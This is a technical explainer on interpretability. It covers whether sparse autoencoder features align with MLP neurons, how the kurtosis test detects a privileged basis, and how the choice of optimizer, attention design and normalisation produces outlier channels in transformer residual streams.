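# Sparse Autoencoder Features, the Neuron Basis and the Kurtosis Test for a Privileged Basis

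## Neurons, directions and what makes a basis privileged

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying these vectors and the weights that connect them. A vector may have thousands of entries, so researchers need smaller units that a person can label one at a time.

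Researchers can analyze a network's activations in terms of neurons or features. A neuron is a single coordinate in certain layers, defined by the architecture. A feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors that stands for one property of the input, such as Arabic script. Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. They commonly use kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, to investigate whether these features lie along single neurons or point in arbitrary directions.

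### One feature, two sets of axes

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so every activation vector is a point in a plane, and the network represents French text by moving that point along the first axis. French at strength 2 then gives the vector (2, 0), so the feature is directly visible in neuron 1.

If the feature's direction is rotated by 45 degrees, French at strength 2 gives roughly (1.41, 1.41). The vector's length is unchanged, and a later layer can still recover the strength of 2 by projecting onto the new direction, (0.71, 0.71). But both neurons now respond to French. If computer code has its own feature at right angles to French, along (0.71, −0.71), then French and code at strength 2 each give neuron 1 an activation of 1.41.

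A basis is a set of axes for reading off coordinates. A rotation swaps one set of perpendicular axes for another while preserving lengths and angles. A basis is *privileged* when the architecture or training makes its axes different from randomly rotated ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used the term more narrowly, for cases where some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the axes.

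### The hidden layer and the residual stream

Two different spaces in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, often get mixed up here. The *residual stream* is a running sum: each layer reads a vector from it, computes something and adds the result back. Two kinds of block alternate along it: attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately. Leaving out constant offsets, an MLP does this to a residual stream vector x:

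MLP(x) = V σ(Ux)

The matrix U reads from the stream, the nonlinear function σ acts on each coordinate separately, and the matrix V writes back to the stream. The vector σ(Ux) is the MLP's hidden layer. Its coordinates are the neurons, and their axes form the neuron basis. The coordinates of x and of the MLP's output are called channels. The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream.

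Many current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the residual stream by two separate matrices. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write a neuron in such a layer as σ(g)·u, where g and u are the neuron's outputs from the two matrices and σ is the activation function. The neuron is still one coordinate of the hidden layer, but its value can now be positive or negative.

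The mix-up has affected comparisons between neurons and learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline, but V has already mixed the neurons together by that point. When they used the hidden layer instead, they needed about 100 times fewer units to account for subject-verb agreement.

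### Why the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes

The ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If French and code lie along the axes of the two-neuron layer, their vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) pass through unchanged. In the 45-degree arrangement, code at strength 2 is (1.41, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (1.41, 0). Projecting that onto the two feature directions gives 1 for French and 1 for code, so the ReLU has halved code and added French, which was absent from the input. The ReLU treats directions unequally because it acts on each axis separately.

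In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified which invertible matrices A can pass through a nonlinearity σ, meaning that some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If σ is the identity function, every A qualifies. For ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors, so a general rotation does not qualify. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that only reorderings qualify for GELU and SiLU, two smoother functions that language models use.

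Godfrey and colleagues also checked the algebra on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered far better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

The fact that the axes are special to the computation doesn't show that training makes use of them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether it does by moving the special axes. He trained small autoencoders on images, using a nonlinearity that acts along a chosen set of directions instead of the usual coordinates. He then counted how many activation vectors fell inside a narrow cone as it swept from one direction to another. After training, the vectors clustered around the chosen directions and showed no preference for the ordinary axes. In untrained networks, they didn't cluster this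 way. The layer he measured had no nonlinearity directly before it, so the clustering had to come from what the weights had learned. This is a very direct causal test, but the networks are tiny and the result may not carry over to a large language model.

### Why the residual stream should have no special axes

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream itself. Every block reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, and those matrices can absorb a rotation. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, set out the algebra compactly. Let Q be any rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace x by Qx, the reading matrix U by UQᵀ and the writing matrix V by QV. The new MLP computes

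QV σ(UQᵀQx) = QV σ(Ux) = Q·MLP(x)

The rotation cancels before it reaches the nonlinearity, and the writing matrix applies it again afterwards. Adding the result to the stream gives Qx + Q·MLP(x), which is the old sum rotated by Q. The same substitution works for attention. If we also rotate the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, the new model gives exactly the same outputs as the old one, but with different numbers in its channels.

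The normalisation steps between blocks differ in how they treat rotations. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved the rotation equivalence for RMSNorm models and showed how to convert LayerNorm models by folding the subtraction into neighbouring matrices. They then rotated the stream so that its least important directions fell on separate channels, and deleted those channels. This removed up to a quarter of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

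By this argument, a feature in the stream should point in an arbitrary direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that such a feature would put roughly 1/√d of its size on each of d channels, or just under 3% in a stream of 1,280 channels. However, the argument covers only what the architecture favours. Trained models do have special axes in the stream, and the Adam optimizer is the main suspected cause.

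### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of input, which makes them less useful as units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

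A leading explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Suppose three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one is active at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When two are active together at that strength, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so two are rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn this kind of arrangement. Given five features and two dimensions, a network with frequently active features represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It represented more than two when features were sparse, despite the interference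 between them.

Superposition in a layer of neurons makes some of them polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the 45-degree example, neuron 1 responds to both French and code, yet there are only two features in two dimensions, and a rotation would separate the features perfectly. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that makes the same distinction.

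### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. An SAE looks for a longer list of directions. It describes each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here f holds one number per feature, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise, on average over many activation vectors,

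‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Minimizing the squared distance makes the reconstruction accurate. The sum, weighted by λ, penalizes active features and so pushes most entries of f to zero. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each column of D at 1, so that the SAE could not lower the penalty simply by shrinking f and enlarging D. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a hidden layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Later designs often change the ReLU or the penalty but keep the same overall structure.

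Each feature has an *encoder vector*, a row of E, and a *decoder vector*, a column of D. The SAE detects the feature by projecting an activation onto the encoder vector, and an active feature adds its decoder vector to the reconstruction. The two vectors can differ considerably. Suppose two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If the SAE detected them along those same directions, each would activate the other at 80% strength. An encoder vector of (1, −1.33) for the first feature avoids this, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.8, 0.6). Whether the first feature counts as a neuron then depends on which vector one inspects, since only its decoder vector lies on the axis of neuron 1. In a replication published alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between features' encoder and decoder vectors (1 means the same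 direction, 0 a right angle).

Nothing in the loss refers to neurons. Rotate the activation vectors, and an SAE whose encoder and decoder rotate with them scores exactly the same. If an SAE trained on a hidden layer finds decoder vectors that lie along single neurons, the likely source is the activations themselves. (The optimizer is a possible exception, since Adam rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.)

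### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of neurons and features tend to run together three claims:

1. The neuron basis is privileged.
2. Features align with the neuron basis.
3. Neurons are the right units for explaining the model.

A basis can be privileged without any feature lying along it. For example, three neurons with a ReLU could represent three features along (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). No entry is negative, so each feature passes through the ReLU unchanged. A random rotation of the three features would generally introduce negative entries, which the ReLU would set to zero. The axes therefore matter, even though each feature uses two neurons and shares each of them with another feature. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in toy models with a ReLU on a hidden layer of five neurons, trained on ten features. As the features became sparser, the best solutions shifted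 from neurons that each represented one feature towards neurons shared by several, and some networks contained both kinds.

Neurons can be poor units of explanation even when features align with them. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four kinds of input, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixture. Because one neuron gives only one axis, A and B are both perfectly aligned with it, but the neuron's firing doesn't show which of them was present.

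Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, provide a less artificial case. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the weights of one neuron. In one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B, the typical such feature fires about a third as often as its neuron. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so over their full range. Their weaker activations fell into several clusters, each coherent on its own.

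## How kurtosis measures concentration on a few coordinates

A vector that lies along one neuron has one large entry and zeros everywhere else, while a vector in an arbitrary direction has many entries of moderate size. Kurtosis summarizes this difference in a single number, so researchers can test thousands of vectors without inspecting each one by hand.

The kurtosis of a distribution is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Every Gaussian (bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its mean or width, and distributions that produce occasional extreme values have a higher kurtosis. Some papers, including *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026), report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a Gaussian has a value of 0.

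### The kurtosis of one vector

To get a kurtosis for a single vector v, treat its d coordinates as d samples from a distribution. If m is their mean, the standard (centred) formula is

centred κ = (1/d) Σ(vᵢ − m)⁴ / [(1/d) Σ(vᵢ − m)²]²

Many researchers skip the subtraction of the mean, which leaves the uncentred formula:

κ = d · Σvᵢ⁴ / (Σvᵢ²)²

For (2, 0, 0, 0), the fourth powers sum to 16 and the squares sum to 4, so κ = 4 · 16 / 16 = 4. A rotation can turn this vector into (1, 1, 1, 1), whose fourth powers sum to 4, so κ = 4 · 4 / 16 = 1. The denominator depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves, so the whole change comes from the fourth powers.

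Let pᵢ = vᵢ² / Σv² be the share of the vector's squared length on neuron i. The shares add up to 1, and κ = d · Σpᵢ². So κ depends only on how the squared length is divided among the neurons, not on the signs of the entries or the overall length of the vector.

The two formulas nearly agree when positive and negative entries roughly cancel, as they do in most random directions. They can differ a lot after a ReLU, which leaves no negative entries. If a third of the neurons fire at equal strength and the rest output zero, the uncentred value is 3 and the centred value is 1.5. Centred kurtosis is undefined for the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) because its variance is zero.

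Both versions are in use. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) centre the values in *From Attention to Activation*. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) leave them uncentred in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, because they use kurtosis to predict trouble with 8-bit numbers, and the hardware rescales activations without shifting them. From here on, κ without a qualifier means the uncentred version, which measures concentration more directly.

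Kurtosis can be computed before or after averaging over tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compute it for each token's vector and then average. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take each neuron's root mean square over many inputs and then compute one kurtosis across neurons. (They found that centring made no qualitative difference to this measure.) The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose 2,048 tokens each activate a different one of 2,048 neurons, all at the same strength. Every token's vector has a kurtosis of 2,048, the maximum, but the neurons all have the same root mean square, so the second method gives 1, the minimum. The second method detects neurons that are large across the whole dataset. The first is the relevant one for features because it detects vectors concentrated on a few neurons,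 even if those neurons differ from token to token.

### What a random direction scores

A value of κ means little without knowing what a vector unrelated to the neurons would score. To draw a random direction, sample d independent values from a standard Gaussian to form a vector g, then divide g by its length r. The result, u = g/r, is equally likely to point anywhere, and it is independent of r. Elhage and colleagues base their kurtosis test on this way of sampling. The expected kurtosis follows in four steps:

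1. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian value averages 3, so Σgᵢ⁴ averages 3d.
2. The squared length r² is a sum of d squared Gaussian values, and its square, r⁴, averages d(d + 2).
3. Since Σgᵢ⁴ = r⁴ · Σuᵢ⁴, and r is independent of u, Σuᵢ⁴ averages 3d / [d(d + 2)] = 3/(d + 2).
4. The vector u has length 1, so κ = d · Σuᵢ⁴, which averages 3d/(d + 2).

For d = 2,048 this baseline is about 2.997. Random directions vary around it with a standard error near √(24/d), or about 0.11, so most score between 2.8 and 3.2. In *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian on finite regular graphs*, Clark and Del Maestro (2015) derived the exact mean and variance for random directions whose entries sum to zero, which is the centred case. The mean is 3 − 6/(d + 1) and the variance is 24d(d − 2)(d − 3) / [(d + 5)(d + 3)(d + 1)²]. At d = 2,048, centring therefore makes almost no difference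 to the baseline.

### Why sums of random features also score 3

An activation vector usually contains many features at once, so the baseline for single directions has to be extended to sums. Elhage and colleagues did this in their work on the residual stream. They argued that if a model has no privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction, so its entries look like Gaussian samples. Scaling a feature by its strength keeps its entries Gaussian, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, each entry of the sum has variance Σaⱼ²/d, which is the same for every coordinate. The vector's kurtosis is therefore still about 3, however many features are active and however unequal their strengths.

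A kurtosis reliably above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis could also give 3 if the features' own activations were Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because many features seem to be sparse.

The argument treats the feature directions as fresh random draws, but researchers apply it to a trained model, which has one fixed set. If the same feature dominates every token, then every token has roughly that feature's kurtosis, which might be 2.9 or 3.1 by chance. Averaging over a million tokens would not remove this small deviation from 3.

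### Worked cases with 2,048 neurons

If a vector has equal weights on k neurons and zeros elsewhere, each of those neurons has a share of 1/k. Then Σpᵢ² = k · (1/k)² = 1/k, and κ = d/k. With d = 2,048, a vector on a single neuron has κ = 2,048, and one spread evenly over ten neurons has κ ≈ 205. Equal magnitude on every neuron gives κ = 1, the lowest possible value.

A vector with equal weights of mixed sign on 683 neurons has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a random direction, even though it is exactly zero on the other two thirds of the neurons and a random direction has hardly any exact zeros. A kurtosis near 3 therefore doesn't establish that a direction is random.

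The formula d/k also means that κ changes slowly until a vector is sparse. Silencing half the neurons in an evenly spread vector only raises κ from 1 to 2, while going from ten active neurons to one raises it from 205 to 2,048. Hurley and Rickard (2008) saw the same behaviour when they compared 15 measures of sparsity in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. One of these measures, Σv⁴/(Σv²)², is κ without the factor d, and it met three of their six criteria. Restoring the factor d fixes two of the failures, because appending zeros to a vector then raises the score and duplicating every entry leaves it unchanged.

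In the remaining failure, κ rises slightly even though the entries become slightly more equal, as when (0.3, 1, 2) changes to (0.31, 0.99, 2). The two smaller entries now contribute less to the squared length, so the largest entry has a bigger share. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, met all six criteria. Kurtosis has the advantage of a simple baseline for random directions.

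### One strong neuron in a Gaussian background

Real vectors are rarely all on one neuron or perfectly even. A more realistic case is a vector in which one neuron holds a share s of the squared length and the rest looks Gaussian. The strong neuron contributes s² to Σpᵢ². The other neurons hold 1 − s between them and contribute about 3(1 − s)²/d. Multiplying the sum by d gives

κ ≈ ds² + 3(1 − s)²

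With d = 2,048 and s = 0.05, the two terms are 5.12 and 2.71, so κ is about 7.8. That is far above the range for random directions, even though 95% of the squared length lies in other coordinates. With s = 0.01, κ is only about 3.15, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single vector. With s = 0.10, κ is about 23.

The first term grows with d, so kurtosis values from models of different widths aren't directly comparable. The same 5% share gives about 4 in a layer of 512 neurons and about 44 in a layer of 16,384. Kaul and colleagues analysed this kind of vector for the residual stream, with one entry of size α added to Gaussian noise of variance 1. If α stays fixed while d grows, the large entry's share shrinks and the kurtosis falls towards 3. But the largest activations in their trained models exceeded d, and setting α = d gives a centred kurtosis of about d − 4. They therefore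 expect larger models of a given architecture to have higher kurtosis.

### The effective number of neurons

Dividing d by κ gives a number that is easier to interpret:

d/κ = (Σvᵢ²)² / Σvᵢ⁴

This is the *participation ratio*. It equals k for a vector with equal weights on k neurons, so it measures the effective number of neurons. According to Clark and Del Maestro, physicists introduced it to describe how many atoms take part in a vibration of a disordered lattice. Outside physics, *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* uses its reciprocal to count the significant components of an eigenvector.

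Papers define the inverse participation ratio differently. Clark and Del Maestro define the participation ratio as a fraction of all sites, 1/κ, so their *inverse* participation ratio equals the uncentred kurtosis. The finance paper leaves out the factor d, so its inverse ratio ranges from 1/d to 1.

For a random direction, the effective number is about d/3 rather than d, because Gaussian entries vary in size. The share of squared length on the largest k neurons helps distinguish cases that κ can't. The table gives all three measures for d = 2,048.

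| Vector | κ | Effective number of neurons | Share on the top ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron only | 2,048 | 1 | 100% |
| Ten neurons, equal weights | 205 | 10 | 100% |
| 5% on one neuron, the rest Gaussian | 7.8 | 262 | about 9% |
| Random direction | 2.997 | 683 | about 5% |
| 683 neurons, equal weights of mixed sign | 3.0 | 683 | 1.5% |
| All neurons, equal magnitude | 1 | 2,048 | 0.5% |

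Kurtosis also limits these shares. The largest single share is between κ/d and √(κ/d), and the top k neurons can hold at most √(kκ/d) in total. A vector with κ = 3 in 2,048 dimensions therefore can't have more than 3.8% of its squared length on any one neuron, or more than about 12% on any ten. Many distributions of shares are compatible with a kurtosis of 3, but it rules out a vector that lies mostly along a handful of neurons. At κ = 205, the largest share could be anything from 10% to 32%, so it is worth reporting the top shares alongside the kurtosis.

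### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the vectors. They might be activation vectors from many tokens or the decoder vectors of an SAE, and they must be in the coordinates under test. For the neuron basis, that means the MLP's hidden layer after the nonlinearity.
2. Compute κ for each vector, then look at the mean and the spread.
3. Draw a random rotation matrix, apply it to every vector and compute κ again.
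4. Compare the two sets of values, and repeat with several rotations.

A random rotation points any fixed vector in a random direction, so its expected κ becomes 3d/(d + 2). Elhage and colleagues used this to check their measurements. The rotated activations had a κ of almost exactly 3, while the originals had a far higher one. Ji and colleagues describe the mechanism as a version of the central limit theorem. If the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, mixing them through a dense orthogonal matrix shrinks their excess kurtosis by a factor of roughly d, because each new coordinate averages over many old ones.

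The rotation is useful even though theory already predicts the answer, because it catches mistakes in how the vectors were combined. Suppose a researcher pools the entries of all the vectors into one sample instead of computing κ for each vector. If half the vectors are three times as long as the others, the pooled sample scores about 4.9 even when every vector points in a random direction, because it mixes a narrow Gaussian with a wide one. A rotation would leave the score at about 4.9, so the researcher could tell that the neurons were not responsible for it.

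Rotations also give a better error bar for the mean κ. The standard error would be only about 0.001 for 10,000 independent random directions, but activation vectors are not independent, because tokens from the same text share features. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors preserves the angles between them, so the variation in the mean from one rotation to the next reflects how much the vectors overlap.

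The rotation has to be random. Kaul and colleagues illustrate the effect with a special rotation that maps the axis of a single outlier onto the direction in which all entries are equal. The centred kurtosis then drops to 3 because subtracting the mean removes the outlier, while the uncentred kurtosis drops to nearly 1 because the entries are almost identical.

Even with a good baseline, a few vectors can dominate the mean kurtosis. Clark and Del Maestro saw this in the eigenvectors of random graphs. Most had a kurtosis close to 3, but in sparsely connected graphs a few had only two nonzero entries and a kurtosis of d/2. At d = 2,048, adding one such vector to 999 random directions would raise the mean from 3 to 4 and leave the median almost unchanged.

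## Kurtosis of activation vectors in the residual stream

If the residual stream has no special axes, each of its activation vectors should have a kurtosis near 3. In most trained transformers the kurtosis is much higher. Engineers first saw signs of this while trying to make large models cheaper to run.

### Outlier channels

Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need. The simplest method rescales a set of numbers so that the largest has magnitude 127, then rounds them all to whole numbers. If the largest value is 3, the values that can be stored are about 0.02 apart. If it is 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and any number with magnitude below about 0.24 is rounded to zero. A single extreme value can therefore make all the others much less precise.

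Dettmers et al. (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that these extreme values occur in only a few channels. They called a channel an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. As models grew towards 6 billion parameters, values up to 20 times larger than those in other channels appeared in about a quarter of the layers and then spread. At 6.7 billion parameters, they affected every layer and 75% of token positions. One sequence of text contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels.

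Setting the six outlier channels to zero worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600–1,000%, while zeroing six random channels worsened it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier channels in 16 bits and stored everything else in 8 bits, which preserved the model's performance.

Size alone doesn't produce outlier channels. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same criterion to another family of models and found no outlier channels in any of the fully trained models or the 6-billion-parameter variants. Even with a threshold of 4.2, chosen so that one channel in the 410-million-parameter model would qualify, most of the models had none.

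### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues asked why the large values sat in single channels. They trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels and counted every value with a magnitude above 6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels had at least one such value in a test set of 131,072 tokens.

A magnitude cutoff of 6 for outliers only makes sense for activations of a certain overall size, so "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" introduced the kurtosis test, which needs no cutoff. The mean kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian, across the layers, but it was no longer far above 3 after a random rotation of the activations. If one of 1,280 channels is 20 times the standard deviation of the rest and the others look Gaussian, the kurtosis is about 74.

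The researchers first suspected LayerNorm because it subtracts the mean across channels and normally gives each channel its own learned scale. Both operations depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all channels. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were as heavy-tailed as before or slightly more so, which showed that LayerNorm was not needed to produce the outliers.

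The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store a limited number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might avoid this by keeping large and small features in separate channels. If so, rotating the trained model's residual stream should increase its loss, because a rotation mixes the channels. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The baseline loss was 3.02 nats (the unit of prediction loss), and the rotation changed it by much less than a different random seed would have.

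That test covered only running a trained model. Rounding could still have affected the gradients during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the *shared rotation* model, every block applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and its inverse when writing back, so all the blocks worked in one coordinate system while the stream used another. In the *independent rotations* model, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models performed about as well as the baseline, so transformers don't need a privileged basis in the stream to train well.

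| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's own coordinates | Kurtosis in the coordinates that MLPs read |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In the shared rotation model, the outliers aligned with the coordinates in which the blocks compute, not those in which the stream sums their outputs. This is strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis. The independent rotations model had only slight outliers, which suggests that many layers have to build up the same channel before it becomes extreme.

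Elhage and colleagues then suspected Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so it depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and the outliers appeared in those same coordinates. They considered this conclusion provisional because they had ruled out the alternatives they knew of but had not tested Adam itself.

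### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

An optimizer uses the gradient g of the loss to adjust a list of weights θ and lower the loss. Rotating the residual stream also rotates this list. If the weights become Qθ, the gradient becomes Qg. The question is whether an optimizer that starts from the rotated model produces a rotated copy of the original result.

1. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts ηg, where η is the learning rate. From the rotated weights it reaches Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg), which is the original result rotated by Q.
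2. SGD with momentum replaces g with a running average m of past gradients. The average of rotated gradients is the rotated average, so the equivalence still holds.
3. Adam also keeps a running average v of the squared gradient, with a separate value for each weight. It subtracts ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, and does the division weight by weight. Squaring and dividing separate entries does not commute with a rotation, so the equivalence breaks.

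Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (3, 1). If we ignore the learning rate and the minus sign, SGD moves the weights along (3, 1). On Adam's first step, m is g and v is g², so both weights move by the same amount, along (1, 1).

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (1.41, 2.83). SGD moves along that vector, which is (3, 1) again after rotating back. Adam moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is (1.41, 0) after rotating back, so the second weight no longer changes even though the optimizer and gradient are the same.

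If the starting weights are random and favour no direction, SGD cannot favour one set of axes over another, but Adam can. This explains how training could make the axes special, but not why a few channels grow so large. One clue is that the largest weights in Kaul and colleagues' models were those acting on the outlier channels, so the optimizer must have given these weights unusually large updates.

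### Swapping the optimizer

The direct test is to train the same model twice, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the test is practical only for a very small model.

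Kaul and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 130-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture. The centred kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's squared-gradient average but drops momentum. It was 5.0 with SGD with momentum and 3.2 with plain SGD, even though both SGD runs were eight times longer. The SGD run with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam (25.3 against 26.6), so poor training can't explain the low values.

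SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, however. Kaul and colleagues therefore built an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which changes only the coordinates. Each parameter tensor gets its own fixed random orthogonal matrix Q. At every step, the optimizer does three things:

1. It multiplies the gradient by Q.
2. It applies Adam's usual rule to the rotated gradient.
3. It multiplies the resulting step by Qᵀ and updates the weights.

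In the same 130-million-parameter setup, OrthoAdam reached a kurtosis of 3.0 with a perplexity of 26.8, nearly the same as Adam's. This is the clearest evidence that the coordinates in which Adam operates affect kurtosis.

In their larger experiments, Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a change to attention. Standard attention uses the softmax function, so each head's weights over the available tokens must sum to 1. When no token is relevant, a head usually puts most of this weight on the first token, where the most extreme activations also occur. Kaul and colleagues replaced softmax with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's total weight can be close to 0. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model fell from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 at later tokens, with no loss of performance.

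The separate effects are less tidy. The table gives centred kurtosis, averaged over layers, for two architectures with 130 million parameters.

| Changes | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

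In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the excess kurtosis at later tokens but barely reduced it at the first token. In Llama 2, it had almost no effect unless combined with softmax-1.

Normalisation also affects kurtosis. With both changes in place, the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a kurtosis of 3.0 when its normalisation used a single scale, 381 when each channel had its own scale, and 188 with LayerNorm.

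This changes how to interpret the earlier LayerNorm experiment. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can form without per-channel scales, but they trained that model with Adam. Kaul and colleagues found outliers with per-channel scales even when Adam worked in rotated coordinates. Outlier channels seem to have several possible causes, so removing one may have no visible effect while another remains.

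### Optimizers that act on whole matrices

Muon is a newer optimizer that avoids Adam's weight-by-weight rescaling. If the gradient of a weight matrix is G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values, Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ. If the residual stream rotates so that G becomes GQᵀ, the update becomes UVᵀQᵀ, which is the original update with the same rotation applied, so Muon, like SGD, has no built-in preference for the axes.

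Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested Muon on 1.4-billion-parameter models with the Llama architecture, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Muon is slow on the large embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, so by default they kept Adam for that matrix. They also tried normalisation with a single scale, and a learned matrix, placed next to the embeddings, that spreads outliers across channels.

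| Optimizer | Single-scale normalisation | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | no | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | no | no | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | no | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Only the full combination kept it near zero, and it still did so in a longer run on a trillion tokens. At full precision, the 100-billion-token version averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. A fairly large transformer can therefore be trained without developing outlier channels, with little or no loss in benchmark performance.

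He et al. reached a similar result by combining SOAP, which rotates gradients into coordinates suited to each matrix, with a transformer block that has no normalisation. Converting their 125-million-parameter model to 8 bits raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. The same conversion raised the perplexity of a standard model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4.

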